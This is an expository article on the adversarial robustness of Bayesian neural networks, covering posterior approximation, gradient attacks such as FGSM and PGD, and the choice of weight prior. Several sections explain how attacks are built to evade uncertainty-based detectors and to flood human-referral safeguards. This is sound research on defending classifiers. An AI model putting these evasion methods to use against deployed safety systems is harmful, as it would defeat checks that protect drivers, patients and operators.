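# The adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks and the choice of weight prior

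## Bayesian neural networks and adversarial attacks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training data, and the trained network uses that setting for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over the weights. It predicts by averaging the predictions of all the networks in that distribution, with more probable networks counting for more. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the first half of the 1990s, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) recount in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

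An adversarial attack is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Even image classifiers that do very well on ordinary test pictures are vulnerable to such attacks. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes changes that a person cannot see but that make the network put the picture in a different class. Researchers disagree about whether averaging over weights makes a classifier harder to attack, and about whether the choice of weight prior affects this.

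### From prior to prediction

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ that the designer fixes before seeing any data. The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance, α². A small α² puts nearly all the probability on networks with weights close to zero, while a large α² spreads it to networks with large weights as well. Gillis and Trappenberg think the effect of the choice of prior has not been examined enough. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, defend the plain Gaussian against the charge that it is an empty default, and cite several recent papers in which BNNs with similarly simple priors achieve state-of-the-art performance.

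The likelihood, p(D | θ), measures how well one setting of the weights explains the training data D. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores (the logits) into class probabilities that sum to one. The likelihood is the product, over all training examples, of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the data are in:

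p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

For a new input x, the class probabilities come from averaging the network's output over the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In practice, one samples several weight settings from the posterior, runs the input through each resulting network, and averages the networks' class probabilities. The prediction is the class with the highest average.

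Up to a constant, the log posterior is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct labels minus ‖θ‖²/(2α²), where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Halving α² therefore doubles the penalty on large weights. Ordinary networks are often trained with the same penalty, called weight decay. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out this correspondence. Training with weight decay finds the peak of the posterior, whereas a BNN uses the whole posterior. The prior can still matter when there is a lot of data, because modern networks have so many weights, even though the likelihood term grows with every example and the penalty does not. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) argues that in large BNNs the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior.

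The trouble lies in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The term p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over every weight setting that the prior allows:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Blundell and colleagues explain that nobody can compute such integrals exactly for a neural network, because it has too many weights and its functional form does not lend itself to exact integration. Even a very small network for 28 × 28 pixel images, with three hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units, has about 30,000 weights, so trying just two values per weight would mean evaluating 2^30,000 networks. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a method that explores the neighbourhood of one good solution can miss most of the others. Every BNN of practical size therefore uses an approximate posterior, and a claim about "BNNs" is primarily a claim about that approximation.

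### Approximating the posterior

Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, in which each weight has its own independent Gaussian with a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ. Fitting q means making it as close as possible to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The divergence from q to the posterior contains the unknown evidence, but only as an additive constant:

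KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) = log p(D) − ELBO

ELBO = E[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The expectation E runs over weights drawn from q. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, whoever maximises the ELBO also minimises the divergence, without ever computing the evidence. And since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed log p(D), which explains its full name, the evidence lower bound. Its first term rewards a good fit to the data. Its second term charges for every departure from the prior, and for Gaussians it has a closed form:

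KL(q ‖ p(θ)) = ½ Σ [ (mᵢ² + sᵢ²)/α² − 1 − log(sᵢ²/α²) ]

The KL term in the MFVI objective penalizes means for their distance from zero and standard deviations for differing from α. A smaller α² increases the penalty on large values of either. The prior variance affects MFVI only through this term.

Blundell and colleagues turned this objective into a training procedure called Bayes by Backprop. At each step, the algorithm draws a standard Gaussian number z for every weight, sets the weight to mᵢ + sᵢz, computes the resulting network's loss, and passes the gradient back to the means and standard deviations. The procedure learns twice as many numbers as ordinary training, which is a small increase by Bayesian standards. Its approximation of the posterior is crude because independent Gaussians cannot represent that two weights work well only in combination, and they describe only one of the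 posterior's many peaks.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the weights instead of fitting a formula. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects the simulation's errors. Given enough rounds, the accepted points are samples from the exact posterior. But every step needs a gradient over the entire training set, and Izmailov and colleagues report that a single sample can take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the data. They ran their sampler on 512 of Google's specialised processors and presented it as a research tool, not a practical method.

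Many papers call HMC the gold standard, which is fair only in comparison with the alternatives. When Izmailov and colleagues compared independent runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement, but some individual weights clearly came from different distributions in different runs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) used the same samples and found that the runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on certain kinds of corrupted image. HMC is still the best available reference, and Izmailov and colleagues found that MFVI, the standard form of variational inference, matched its predictions less closely than a deep ensemble did. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a handful of ordinary networks trained from different random starts.

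Sampling is getting faster. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling as the future of the field, collect results from newer samplers on image networks of 11 to 73 million weights and say that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. They also recommend dropping the strict accept-or-reject correction at this scale because it rejects too many proposals. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more cautious assessment, that large-scale sampling is feasible enough to be useful but that a run can look settled for a very long time before it reaches the posterior.

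The experiments on attacks use two further approximations, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space variational inference. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, averaging the outputs of several passes, each through a different random sub-network. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. It needs hardly any change to an ordinary network. Function-space variational inference defines the optimisation over the functions that the weights produce instead of over the weights themselves, because a prior on individual weights gives little indication of how the whole network will behave. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, describe it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in computer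 vision.

### How an attack works

An attacker starts from an input x with correct label y and looks for a change η that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible, subject to a limit on size:

maximise ℓ(x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The limit ε is the attack radius. An adversarial example is an input x + η within that radius of x that the classifier gets wrong.

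The changes that a given radius allows depend on the norm used to measure them. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ radius of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Shifting all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, so the same radius allows a much larger total change in L∞ than in L2. Most experiments on BNNs use L∞. Feng and colleagues use the customary radii of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) is a recent exception, with attacks bounded in L2.

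Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a network of any size, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within the L∞ radius would increase it more. Each shift is tiny, but together they can do a lot of harm because there are many of them and they all increase the loss. Real losses are curved, so the best direction at x may be a poor one a short distance away. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the point back inside the radius if it has left. PGD typically uses 20 or 40 steps and is normally much stronger than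 the single-step attack.

Both methods need gradients, so they require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and the parameters. For a BNN, Feng and colleagues also include the ability to draw samples from the posterior. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker, because a defence that works only while its details stay secret offers little assurance.

### Two gradients for an averaged prediction

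A BNN complicates the attack, because there is no longer one network to differentiate. Suppose the attacker draws M weight settings, and let pᵢ be the probability that network i gives to the correct class. The BNN predicts with the mean of these probabilities, so the loss that matters is the loss of the averaged prediction:

−log( (1/M) Σ pᵢ )

Some published attacks have used the average of the separate losses instead, or equivalently the average of their gradients:

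(1/M) Σ ( −log pᵢ )

The gradients of the two expressions can point in quite different directions. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss weights each network's loss gradient by pᵢ/Σpⱼ, that network's share of the total probability the networks assign to the correct class. Averaging the networks' loss gradients instead gives every network equal weight.

In a BNN that averages two networks on a two-class problem, an attack might leave the first network giving the correct class a probability of 0.9 while driving the second down to 0.01. The BNN's probability for the correct class is then 0.455. Almost all of it comes from the first network, so that is the network whose prediction the attacker has to change. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss with respect to each network's logits is about nine times as large for the first network as for the second. If the attacker instead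 averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses, the second network contributes roughly ten times as much as the first, because cross-entropy is steep where a network is already wrong and nearly flat where it is confidently right. The attack is then directed mostly at the network that is already wrong.

Feng and colleagues therefore argue that an attack on a BNN should target the loss of the averaged prediction. They describe using the average of gradients as weaker for convex losses such as cross-entropy. An even weaker variant samples a single new set of weights at each step. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, trace this variant to early work on the subject and observe that it follows only a noisy version of the mean gradient. A BNN can thus look robust merely because the attack used the wrong gradient.

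A related problem is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients give no useful information for finding them. Rounding alone can cause this in a very confident network. If the probability of the correct class is so close to one that the computer stores it as exactly one, the computed gradient is zero and the attack never leaves its starting point, even if a small change to the input would change the predicted class.

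### Measuring robustness

Blaas and Roberts define the robustness of a BNN at a given input as the size of the smallest change that brings some wrong class level with the correct one in the posterior predictive. Two properties of a classifier give a guaranteed minimum for that distance. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that the function allows:

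‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The margin is the gap between the output for the correct class and the highest output for any other class. If each output has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of radius ε can lower the correct class's output by at most Lε and raise any other output by at most Lε, so the prediction cannot change as long as 2Lε is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, no attack of radius below 0.1 can succeed.

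The guarantee depends on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, so a low Lipschitz constant alone does not show that a network is robust. Halving all the logits of an ordinary network halves its Lipschitz constant, measured on the logits, but it also halves every margin, and the network misclassifies exactly the same inputs as before.

Researchers report both robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack of a given radius, and adversarial loss, the average cross-entropy on the attacked inputs. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 whatever the input has an adversarial loss of 2.3 at any radius and is right about 10% of the time. Another might classify 30% of the attacked images correctly with high confidence but give the correct class a probability of one in a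 million on the rest. Its robust accuracy is three times as high, but its adversarial loss is close to 10, because cross-entropy is very large for confident mistakes. A method may therefore lower adversarial loss by making the network less confident, without making it right more often.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, as Blaas and Roberts note of their own results. A failed attack shows only that one particular search found no adversarial example, so a stronger attack could lower the figure. A mathematical proof can establish that no change within the radius alters the prediction. However, such proofs usually rely on worst-case bounds and fail for many inputs that are in fact safe, so the share of inputs they cover is a lower limit. If an attack leaves 400 of 1,000 test images correctly classified and a proof covers 150 of those 400, true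 robust accuracy lies between 15% and 40%.

A further complication for BNNs is that both the prediction and the attack use a finite number of posterior samples. Feng and colleagues predict with 100 samples and attack with 10 at each step, and say that they found no need for more.

### The two questions

The first question is whether a BNN is more robust than an ordinary network with the same architecture. The *Primer* calls it intuitive that a BNN's uncertainty should give it some natural protection, and Feng and colleagues, who set out to test such claims, accept that the idea is plausible in principle. Besides matching the architectures, a fair test needs an attack suited to each network.

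The second question is whether the prior variance α² changes the answer. Blaas and Roberts reason that the posterior predictive entirely determines a BNN's robustness, and that it depends in turn on the architecture, the data and the prior. With the architecture and data fixed, the designer can choose only the prior, although in practice the approximation method also has an effect. Theorists have given opposite advice about the variance. One argument for a small α² is that small weights keep the Lipschitz constant down. An argument for a wide prior is that it makes the gradients an attacker would follow cancel out when averaged over the posterior.

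## Why safety-critical uses want uncertainty, and whether it exposes attacks

A system that receives only a classifier's best guess can't tell whether that guess is good. If the classifier also outputs a usable measure of uncertainty, a car can slow down when uncertainty is high, and a diagnostic program can pass the image to a doctor instead of answering. This is the main reason to use Bayesian methods in safety-critical work, and it would hold even if BNNs were no harder to attack than ordinary networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* calls these methods essential in high-stakes domains because of their uncertainty estimates, but describes their resistance to attack as underexplored.

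Driving software often uses one component to recognise objects, another to predict their movements and a third to plan the car's path. McAllister and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argued that each component should pass on its uncertainty with its output. Otherwise the planner cannot distinguish a confident judgement that the road is clear from an uncertain one, and an early mistake carries through to the steering. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, instead studied a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They used the network's uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds in advance.

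In medicine, the usual proposal is to refer uncertain cases to a physician. Mobiny and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout to sort skin lesions into seven categories and referred the cases where it was most uncertain. The combined workflow reached 90% accuracy with 35% of cases referred, compared with about 81% for the standard network alone. The test used an existing collection of images rather than a clinical setting, and it did not include adversarial attacks.

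Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a similar safeguard for AI agents. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a posterior over hypotheses about how the world works, rather than over a classifier's weights. Before an agent acts, the safeguard would look for a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and gives the action a relatively high probability of harm. It would block the action if that probability were too high. The results are theorems, and the paper lists the open problems in making them practical. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", and he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to pursue it.

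### Noise in the data and doubt about the model

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the model has seen too little relevant data. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, would remain even with a perfect model. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of predicting a coin toss. The second kind, called epistemic, is uncertainty about the model, because the posterior still contains networks that make different predictions.

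The standard way to separate them uses entropy, written H, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when every class is equally likely. For a BNN the decomposition is

H( E[p(y | x, θ)] ) = E[ H(p(y | x, θ)) ] + I(y; θ)

where E averages over the posterior. On the left is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the data uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second, the model uncertainty, is the mutual information between the label and the weights: how much one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the correct label.

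If a BNN averages two networks on a two-class problem and both give each class a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.693 (using natural logarithms), all of it data uncertainty. If one network instead gives the first class 0.99 and the other gives the second class 0.99, the averaged prediction and the total uncertainty are unchanged. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 is model uncertainty, which is measured by mutual information. An ordinary network has a single setting of the weights, so its mutual information is zero for every input.

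In selective prediction, the system answers when such a measure of uncertainty is at or below a threshold and otherwise rejects the input, leaving it to a person or a fallback procedure. Lowering the threshold leads to more rejections, but if the measure is useful, accuracy on the remaining inputs should rise.

The hope that the same rule would catch attacks rests on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the small, structured part of the space of possible pixel combinations that natural images occupy. An attack makes changes that would not arise naturally, so it should move the image into a region without training data. Training has not forced the networks in the posterior to agree there, so their disagreement should reveal the attack.

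### The dropout detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built an early detector on this assumption. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured how much the class probabilities varied between runs. They also estimated how densely training images of the predicted class clustered around the image in the network's last hidden layer. A logistic regression combined the two measures.

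The detector's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The combined detector reached 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Some of the harmless images had random noise of about the same size as the attacks, so the detector was not merely responding to any change in an image.

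One of the attacks that Feinman and colleagues tested usually lowered the network's uncertainty instead of raising it. The attack was iterative, similar to PGD, and continued well past the point where the network first gave a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, it raised the uncertainty above that of the original image in only 4% of cases, compared with 83% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer. This was probably because the longer attack had carried the image so far into the wrong class that nearly all the random sub-networks agreed on it. The density signal still detected the attack.

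Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors, including both of these signals. The dropout signal flagged 75% of their attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about the detector. Their first attack designed to evade the detector also failed, with 60% still caught. They traced the failure to the attack's objective, in which the uncertainty term varied too widely in size for gradient descent to balance it against the other terms.

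Their second attempt dropped the uncertainty term. They drew several fixed sub-networks, each with its own dropout pattern, and searched for one small change that made all of them give the same wrong class. When every sub-network gives the same class, predictions vary little between runs, so the attack doesn't need to target that variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The attack minimized the average of the sub-networks' separate losses. This suited an attacker who needed the sub-networks to agree on the wrong class, though it is normally a poor choice against an averaged prediction. Carlini and Wagner's loss also stops falling once a network is confident enough in the chosen wrong class, so that network no longer affects the search.

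The detector forced attackers to change images more. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was nearly visible, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it remained imperceptible. Feng and colleagues call the detector broken, but Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", and thought randomisation the most promising direction for further work. The density signal did worse. On CIFAR-10, 80% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images looked more typical of their assigned class than the original images did of theirs.

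### A different measure, and errors in its test

Smith and Gal thought the problem lay partly in using entropy to measure uncertainty. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy even without tampering, so a threshold on entropy raises false alarms. Mutual information should stay low for such a digit, provided the network has seen similar ones, and rise only for inputs unlike the training data.

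They checked this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Overlaying the pixels of two digits gives an image unlike any real digit. Blending them inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gives plausible in-between digits. In both kinds of blend, entropy rose where the class was ambiguous, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the overlaid pixels. This supports the claim that mutual information tracks distance from the data, at least for inputs not optimised to defeat it.

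The test on attacks used photographs of cats and dogs and a large pretrained network with dropout added before its last layer. Detecting attacks by mutual information gave an AUC between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the attack. Detecting them by entropy gave an AUC below 0.5 for every attack and below 0.08 for the iterative ones, so the network appeared much more certain about the attacked photographs than about the untouched ones. Smith and Gal took the results as evidence that even approximate averaging over weights helps, and said that dropout networks are harder to attack. Their success rates do not support the second claim, at least for this network. The iterative attack with the smaller radius changed the label in 90% of cases with dropout and in 76% without.

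Mutual information also has a limitation, which Smith and Gal derived. It cannot exceed the total uncertainty, because the data uncertainty is never negative. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction nearly certain of the wrong class therefore also makes the mutual information nearly zero, even without targeting it.

Feng and colleagues later went through the published code and found three errors:

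- The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using statistics of the images processed together, were still in training mode. Because the code processed clean, noisy and attacked images separately, the detector could pick up differences between the batches instead of between the images.
- The code clipped the noisy control images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran over a range of 255. This wiped out most of the picture and left the controls looking very similar to one another. Their model uncertainty was very low, so the detector accepted them easily and its score went up.
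- The attack applied the softmax a second time, to outputs that were already probabilities. This flattened them and weakened the attack.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of images rejected. The curves were flat or falling, whereas a working detector's curve would rise, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. They did not recompute the AUC, so their curves cannot be compared directly with the original scores, but a flat curve means the detector does no better than rejecting images at random.

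### Whether better inference would help

Smith and Gal attributed the weaknesses they did see to holes in the network's uncertainty, which are regions far from any real digit where the network is still very confident. They found these holes in a dropout network by using an autoencoder to map the space of MNIST-like images in two dimensions. The network confidently classified one image from these regions as a 2, though it was meaningless to a human eye. Combining several separately trained dropout networks closed some of the holes. Smith and Gal concluded that dropout captures only the neighbourhood of one peak of the posterior, and that networks would become harder to fool as inference improved.

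Gaussian processes offer one way to look beyond dropout. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on weights, and its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that simple, untuned thresholds on its uncertainty already rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later largely the same group reached the opposite conclusion. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the uncertainty into the attack, looking for the change η that solves

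minimise ‖η‖₂ subject to confidence(x + η) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + η) ≤ uncertainty(x)

where the confidence is in the wrong class. The second condition requires the attacked image to look no more uncertain than the original. The attack changed the Gaussian process's answer every time, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty down cost the attacker almost nothing. On the task of telling a handwritten 3 from an 8, the average change was 0.030 with the condition and 0.029 without it.

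The same images also misled BNNs that had not been used to make them. On untouched images a BNN was typically uncertain when it was wrong, but on these it was often wrong with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such measures cannot serve as a defence. Their tasks were small, with two classes each and a Gaussian process fitted to only 750 examples, and they did not attack a BNN directly. The experiment establishes that attacks can mislead a BNN while its uncertainty stays low, but it provides less evidence about how reliably they can do so when the BNN is well sampled.

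Feng and colleagues tested whether uncertainty exposes attacks, using four posterior approximations, including HMC. Each test set was half clean images and half attacked ones, and the BNN rejected the images with the highest total uncertainty first. Their summary score, average selective accuracy, is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

Suppose that half the images are attacked, and that the BNN classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Accuracy then starts at 50%. Rejecting images at random keeps it there, for a score of 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the set is gone. The worst possible detector rejects the clean images first, so accuracy reaches 0% at the same point. The highest and lowest possible scores are about 85% and 15%. Feng and colleagues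 give 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be correct if accuracy rose and fell in straight lines, but it follows a curve. For example, after a perfect detector has rejected 20 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 80 are correct, which is 62.5%, whereas a straight line would give 70%.

The most demanding attack, which they call PGD+, has two stages. It spends 40 steps pushing the BNN away from its original answer and another 40 lowering the total uncertainty, always within the same radius of the original image. These are the average selective accuracies for a small convolutional network, in per cent:

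| Posterior approximation | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| MFVI | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 |

The high scores under FGSM help explain the early optimism. One step is often enough to cause a mistake but not to make the network confident in it, so the network is still uncertain about many attacked images. Attacked images that the network still classifies correctly also raise the FGSM scores, which is how two of the scores can exceed 85%. Even ordinary PGD, which targets only accuracy, pushes three of the four approximations well below random. It moves images far into the wrong class, as the long-running attack did in Feinman and colleagues' experiment. On CIFAR-10, where HMC required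 too much computation, the other three methods all scored about 20% under PGD+.

HMC is an exception on MNIST, where it scored 60%. Its uncertainty still partly separated attacked from clean images, even though PGD reduces the same network's robust accuracy to below 1%. Feng and colleagues write that all methods come quite close to the floor, but this result does not. It gives some support to Smith and Gal's expectation about better inference. However, HMC falls below random on FashionMNIST, and its network had only about 100,000 weights, so nobody knows how a larger one would behave. A safety system that has to catch most attacks could not rely much on a score of 60% on handwritten digits.

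Detecting attacks may also be harder than it seems. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr (2022) that a sufficiently good detector could be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion would take a lot of computation. Claims to have built such a detector therefore deserve as much scrutiny as claims to have built a robust classifier.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

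BNNs are a standard tool for recognising inputs that belong to none of the known classes, and they do this well when not under attack. Feng and colleagues tested BNNs trained only on MNIST digits on an equal mix of those digits and clothing pictures from FashionMNIST. Any digit label for a clothing picture is wrong, so a good system should reject those pictures first. Without an attack, all four approximations scored about 84%, close to the maximum possible.

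The attacker then altered only the clothing pictures, to lower their uncertainty. Under PGD the score fell to 47.2% for HMC, 20.0% for Monte Carlo dropout, 18.0% for MFVI and 15.5% for function-space variational inference. HMC again did best, but this time it was slightly worse than random on MNIST too. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the foreign images, the three methods tested scored about 15%, the lowest possible score. A system in this state refers ordinary inputs to its human operator and classifies the foreign ones itself.

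Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, generalised this kind of attack. Their attacker first chooses a distribution π that the BNN should output and then looks for the altered input x′ that brings the posterior predictive as close to it as possible:

minimise KL( π ‖ p(y | x′, D) ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An attacker can make the BNN look uncertain by choosing equal probabilities for all classes as the target, or certain by choosing a single class. The attack's gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Estimating each average from a few samples and dividing gives a biased answer, so Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from sample sets of different sizes. The attacker only needs to be able to sample from the BNN.

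They tried the method on a small BNN trained on MNIST by variational inference, with notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J, as the foreign inputs. Raising the uncertainty of digits was easy, and at an L2 radius of 0.5 it made the BNN nearly useless for telling digits from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is equivalent to shifting every pixel by less than 2% of the range. Lowering the uncertainty of letters was harder, but at the same radius it removed most of the difference in uncertainty between the two sets.

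An attack that raises a model's uncertainty can do damage without causing any wrong answers. If a system refers uncertain cases to people, an attacker could overwhelm them by making the model uncertain about ordinary cases, and the operators might respond by raising the uncertainty threshold for referral.

Uncertainty behaved more as its advocates hope in a much simpler model, a Bayesian linear regression with two inputs that Arce and colleagues fitted to ten data points. When they again tried to raise the uncertainty, most attacks had to move the input away from the training data, and for a point well inside the data, a radius of 1 was not enough to reach the target. Uncertainty in that model grows with distance from the data, so an attacker has to make a large change to the input to affect it. The image experiments suggest that approximate BNNs do not have this property to a useful degree.

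The weakness extends beyond variational methods and images. Arce and colleagues attacked a very small BNN, with a single hidden layer of three units, that predicts the quality of a wine from eleven chemical measurements. They sampled its posterior with a self-tuning version of HMC. An attack of L2 radius 0.7 on the measurements raised the BNN's predicted probability that one wine would score above 7.5 from nearly zero to above 0.9. In a related test, the attacker tried to inflate the wine's predicted market value. Attacks computed on a BNN with a different architecture worked almost as well as attacks computed on the target BNN itself. An attacker who had only a third of the training data did less well, but still moved the prediction more than halfway to the value the attacker wanted.

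## The argument that a small prior variance gives a robust network

Uncertainty does not reliably expose attacks, so a BNN has to resist them by keeping its prediction the same when the input changes slightly. Blaas and Roberts asked whether choosing a small α² would achieve this. A network with small weights responds weakly to changes in its input, so an average of such networks should too. They offered proofs for fully connected networks with an independent, zero-mean Gaussian prior and a posterior approximated by MFVI. One step in the proofs fails, but a weaker version of the result still holds.

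### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

The preference for small weights is familiar from ordinary training, where it takes the form of weight decay, which *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) calls a strong default. In the objective that *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) writes out for a classifier with a Gaussian prior, the penalty ‖θ‖²/(2α²) stands next to the total loss over the n training examples. Training software usually averages the loss over the examples instead of adding it up. Dividing everything by n turns the penalty into λ‖θ‖², with

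λ = 1/(2nα²)

With 5,000 training images, a prior variance of 1 is the same as a weight decay of 0.0001, and a variance of 0.1 is the same as 0.001. On a larger training set, the same prior variance gives a weaker decay. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) likewise notes that the prior's influence fades in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the training set.

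In MFVI, the KL term applies the same weight decay to the means, and it also pulls the spread of each weight towards α.

A penalty that is the same for every weight affects units differently depending on their layer. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves that a Gaussian prior on the weights gives the units a distribution with heavier tails in each successive layer. The equivalent penalty on the units' values is roughly a squared penalty in the first layer and an absolute-value penalty in the second, and it penalizes large values even less in later layers. So even when α² is small, a deep unit is occasionally much larger than is typical for its layer.

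Blaas and Roberts chose a Gaussian prior because it is common and easy to work with. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, there is no theoretical evidence that it is better than other priors.

### From the layers to the averaged prediction

In a network with D layers of weights, layer l multiplies its input by a matrix Wˡ, adds biases and applies an activation function. The norm ‖Wˡ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For L2 distances this is the spectral norm, the matrix's largest singular value. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither ReLU nor the softmax at the end can increase the distance between two inputs. A change in the input therefore grows by a factor of at most ‖W¹‖ in the first layer, ‖W²‖ in the second, and so on, so the Lipschitz constant of a single network is at most the product of these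 norms.

For a BNN, let g(x) be the probability of one class, averaged over the weights. The difference between two averages is at most the average difference, so

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ E[ ‖W¹‖ · ‖W²‖ · … · ‖Wᴰ‖ ] · ‖x − x′‖

In their first proposition, Blaas and Roberts replace the average of the product with the product of the averages:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ E‖W¹‖ · E‖W²‖ · … · E‖Wᴰ‖ · ‖x − x′‖

They do not mention that this replacement requires the weights of different layers to be independent. All weights are independent under both their prior and MFVI, so the proposition holds in the two cases they consider. It need not hold for an exact posterior, where the weights of different layers generally depend on one another.

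The second proposition is that the bound falls as the prior variance α² falls. This holds under the prior because drawing a weight with variance α² is the same as drawing one with variance 1 and multiplying it by α. Each expected norm is therefore proportional to α, and the product over D layers is proportional to αᴰ.

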